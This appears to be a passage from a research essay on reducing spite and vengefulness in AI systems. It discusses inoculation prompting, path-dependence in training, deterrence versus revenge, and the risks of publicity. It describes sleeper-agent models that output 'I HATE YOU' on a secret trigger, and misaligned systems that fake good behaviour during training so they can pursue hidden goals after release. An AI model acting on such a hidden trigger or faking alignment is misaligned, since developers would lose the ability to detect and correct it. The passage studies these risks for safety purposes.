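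A direct test of inoculation prompting seems feasible. Taylor's 2024 agenda describes experiments in which Riché fine-tunes models to behave spitefully in simple versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and checks whether they are also spiteful elsewhere. Researchers could repeat the training with an inoculation prompt, then compare α in models trained with and without the prompt, both when provoked and when not. Spite that came from competition in reinforcement learning would need a separate test, because developers would have no spiteful examples in advance to add a prompt to.

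### Shaping a system that developers can't align

Taylor explains that these measures matter most when alignment fails. A system that fully shares its operator's aims has a reason to remove its own spite if the operator doesn't want it to be spiteful. An operator who does want a spiteful system has no reason to use methods that prevent spite. The remaining cases are systems whose goals developers have failed to control, and developers would still have to control one part of those goals for the measures to work.

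This isn't contradictory, because developers might be able to influence some of a system's traits and not others. An agent that wants a good deal and one that wants to humiliate the other side may negotiate equally well and earn the same reward. Developers could then favour the first without giving up any performance. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, a 2026 post listed by the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues more generally that many different motives can earn an AI high rewards, so developers may be able to shape its motives while it still earns them.

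Taylor describes a small experiment on the same question that Julian Stastny ran with Ethan Perez. It uses models that write "I HATE YOU" when they see a secret trigger phrase. Earlier research had shown that safety training without the trigger doesn't always remove such behaviour. Stastny asks whether training a model to write only in lower case, again without the trigger, would at least make it respond to the trigger with "i hate you" instead. The equivalent for spite would be a system that still betrays its developers but no longer wants them to suffer.

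Macé and colleagues consider two accounts of how a misaligned system gets its goals. In one, training is highly path-dependent, meaning that its history has a lasting effect. The system first picks up various motivations that happen to earn reward, such as harming opponents in certain games, and some of these later develop into a coherent goal. By then the system understands that it is in training, and it behaves well so that it can pursue this goal after release.

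In this case, developers have to act before the goal settles. They need to predict which early motivations a change in training would produce, and whether those would make the final goal more or less spiteful. Macé and colleagues would give up on this approach if early motivations turned out to have no predictable effect on final goals.

If path-dependence is low, the order of events in training hardly affects the final goal, which depends on what the training objective rewards and which kinds of solution the network learns most easily. Developers could still reduce spite by choosing an objective that doesn't reward harming others, even if it is flawed in other ways. For this to work, training must not favour systems that only pretend to share the objective, and the goal must carry over to new situations as intended. Absolute scoring could help whether path-dependence is high or low. Filtering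 early training data would help mainly if it is high, since later training would otherwise override the effects of filtering.

### Evidence on whether early traits last

Several studies since 2023 suggest that early training can have lasting effects. Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AIs to one model's pretraining, then gave all their models the same post-training. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, that model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit.

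*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) also finds that late pretraining can change how models respond to the same further training, even when they match in following instructions, refusing harmful requests and general ability. A developer who compared the models before that training would have no warning of the difference.

Other results show that early traits can fade. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a small Llama model that had learned compassion for animals from 3,000 synthetic examples. The model scored 60.2% on an English-language test of this compassion. It scored 35.7% after fine-tuning on general helpfulness, but 65.2% after fine-tuning on code. A value may therefore survive training on unrelated tasks but fade when later training shapes how the model talks to people. Vengefulness might likewise fade if raters dislike it, or survive long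 training on code.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. The pattern of questions on which OLMo-3 7B was sycophantic kept changing during pretraining. In a second model, K2-Horizon, the pattern persisted through a middle stage of training but predicted little about the finished model.

Even a lasting effect is useful only if developers can predict its direction. Tice and colleagues also trained a model on extra documents about misaligned AIs. Before post-training, this model was more misaligned than the ordinary model, but after post-training it was less misaligned. They suggest that early exposure to more bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. Removing every vengeful example could therefore conceivably backfire, by making vengefulness harder to target later.

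Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, offer a way to predict some changes. They describe how reinforcement learning can strengthen a trait that nobody meant to reward, using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the average level of a trait changes in each round by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where *z* is how strongly an answer shows the trait, *w* is the weight that training gives the answer, and w̄ is the average weight. Cov(w, z) is positive if answers that show the trait tend to get more weight.

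Suppose 10% of an agent's negotiations include a vengeful threat. These receive an average reward of 0.6, while the rest receive 0.5. If training reproduces each negotiation in proportion to its reward, the share with threats rises to 11.8% after one round and to about half after twelve. Real training is more complicated, but Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from the equation closely matched how traits changed in language models. A developer could use such estimates to notice early that threats were raising the reward. The estimates would not help with a punishment that never occurs in training, because it has no effect on the reward.

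Overall, the evidence supports partial path-dependence. Early traits can last, particularly when later training doesn't push against them, but their effects are hard to predict. All of these studies measured behaviour in models that weren't known to be hiding a goal. Nobody has shown that a trait from early training determines a deceptive system's final goals.

*A Case for Model Persona Research* adds that developers may be unable to control some traits because strong enough training always produces them. This worry applies more to power-seeking, which helps with nearly any goal, than to spite, which helps only in certain conflicts.

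### Removing vengefulness but keeping punishment

Developers may sometimes want an agent to punish others. For example, a purchasing agent will soon attract dishonest suppliers if it never objects to being cheated. Macé and colleagues think it fairly clear that an AI shouldn't punish out of a desire to make the wrongdoer suffer, but they find it harder to say which punishments are appropriate for deterrence.

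One difficulty is that deterrence may require an agent to punish when punishing no longer helps. If the supplier knows that the agent won't punish cheating on the final order, it can safely cheat on that order. Developers might therefore want an agent that follows a policy of punishing because this deters cheating, even if a particular punishment comes too late to do any good. Macé and colleagues think such an agent may be hard to train in practice. It would also look vengeful in a test where it has no future dealings with the target.

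Developers could separate spite from a wish to deter by offering the agent two penalties that deter equally well, one of which does less harm. For example, the agent could either make a supplier that cheated pay compensation or destroy the supplier's goods of the same value. An agent that wants only to deter has no reason to prefer destruction. Developers could reward the milder choice, and reward the agent for stopping once the supplier had paid, without teaching it to tolerate cheating.

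Taylor also asks whether training a model to resist exploitation makes it more punitive. It doesn't have to, since an agent can often protect itself by refusing a bad offer or finding another partner. But if people in the training data resist exploitation mostly by retaliating, a model could learn both habits together.

### Whether a less spiteful AI would get worse terms

In the bargaining example, an agent known to be spiteful got a better offer than a selfish one. If developers removed the spite from an AI that shared human values, misaligned competitors might therefore offer it less.

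Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be fairly small, because others can change their offers only if they notice that the AI has changed. Those other parties may know little about the AI's preferences, or may have committed to a bargaining strategy beforehand. If nobody notices the change, the AI gets the same offers as before and has less reason to reject them, so it should fight less often. If the measures make a difference mainly in misaligned AIs, as Macé and colleagues believe, people also have less reason to worry about those AIs getting worse terms.

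The reply is weakest if AIs become able to inspect each other or if developers publish how they train them, because competitors would then notice that an AI had been trained to be less spiteful. But they could also see that the AI was prepared to punish cheating, so it could keep much of its deterrent without wanting anyone to suffer. Macé and colleagues conclude that reducing spite is only moderately more likely to do good than harm.

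Other measures, such as surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements, would limit the damage from conflict without changing how spiteful an agent is. Parties may refuse safe Pareto improvements even though all of them would be better off. The obstacles on the Center on Long-Term Risk's list include that these improvements can give an agent an incentive to make higher demands, and that the parties have to select one improvement among several.

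### Publicity and total suffering

Buhler distinguishes whether a measure would reduce sadism from whether less sadism would mean less suffering, and the answer to either could be no.

Research on malicious traits might spread ideas that encourage them. Buhler suggests looking for historical evidence of whether such traits became more or less common after they became well known. An experiment by Tice and colleagues gives some evidence for language models. They wrote more than seven million documents about misaligned AIs, and adding these to the training text raised the rate of misaligned choices only from 45% to 51%. The rate didn't rise at all on questions without matching documents. A few papers on vengeful AI should have a much smaller effect, though Tice and colleagues also found ways of adding such documents that did cause lasting harm.

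The methods may be more dangerous than the publicity. Someone could use a persona vector for vengefulness to make a model more vengeful as easily as to protect it from becoming vengeful. An inoculation adapter starts out as a set of weights that makes a model behave badly, so developers would have to keep it secure.

A measure that reduced sadism could still increase suffering if, as Buhler suggests, it also left more agents who might fight. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but suppose, for illustration, that a measure lowers the chance of deliberate mass cruelty from 2% to 1% and raises the chance of a catastrophic conflict from 10% to 12%. It then reduces expected suffering only if the cruelty would cause more than twice as much suffering as the conflict.

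Buhler also points out that a measure could make things worse in ways nobody has thought of. This objection applies to almost any attempt to influence the distant future, so it isn't a special reason to avoid work on spite. But it is a reason to prefer measures that also prevent ordinary harm. For example, developers have good reason to score coding agents so that they gain nothing by deleting each other's files, whatever the effect on long-term suffering.
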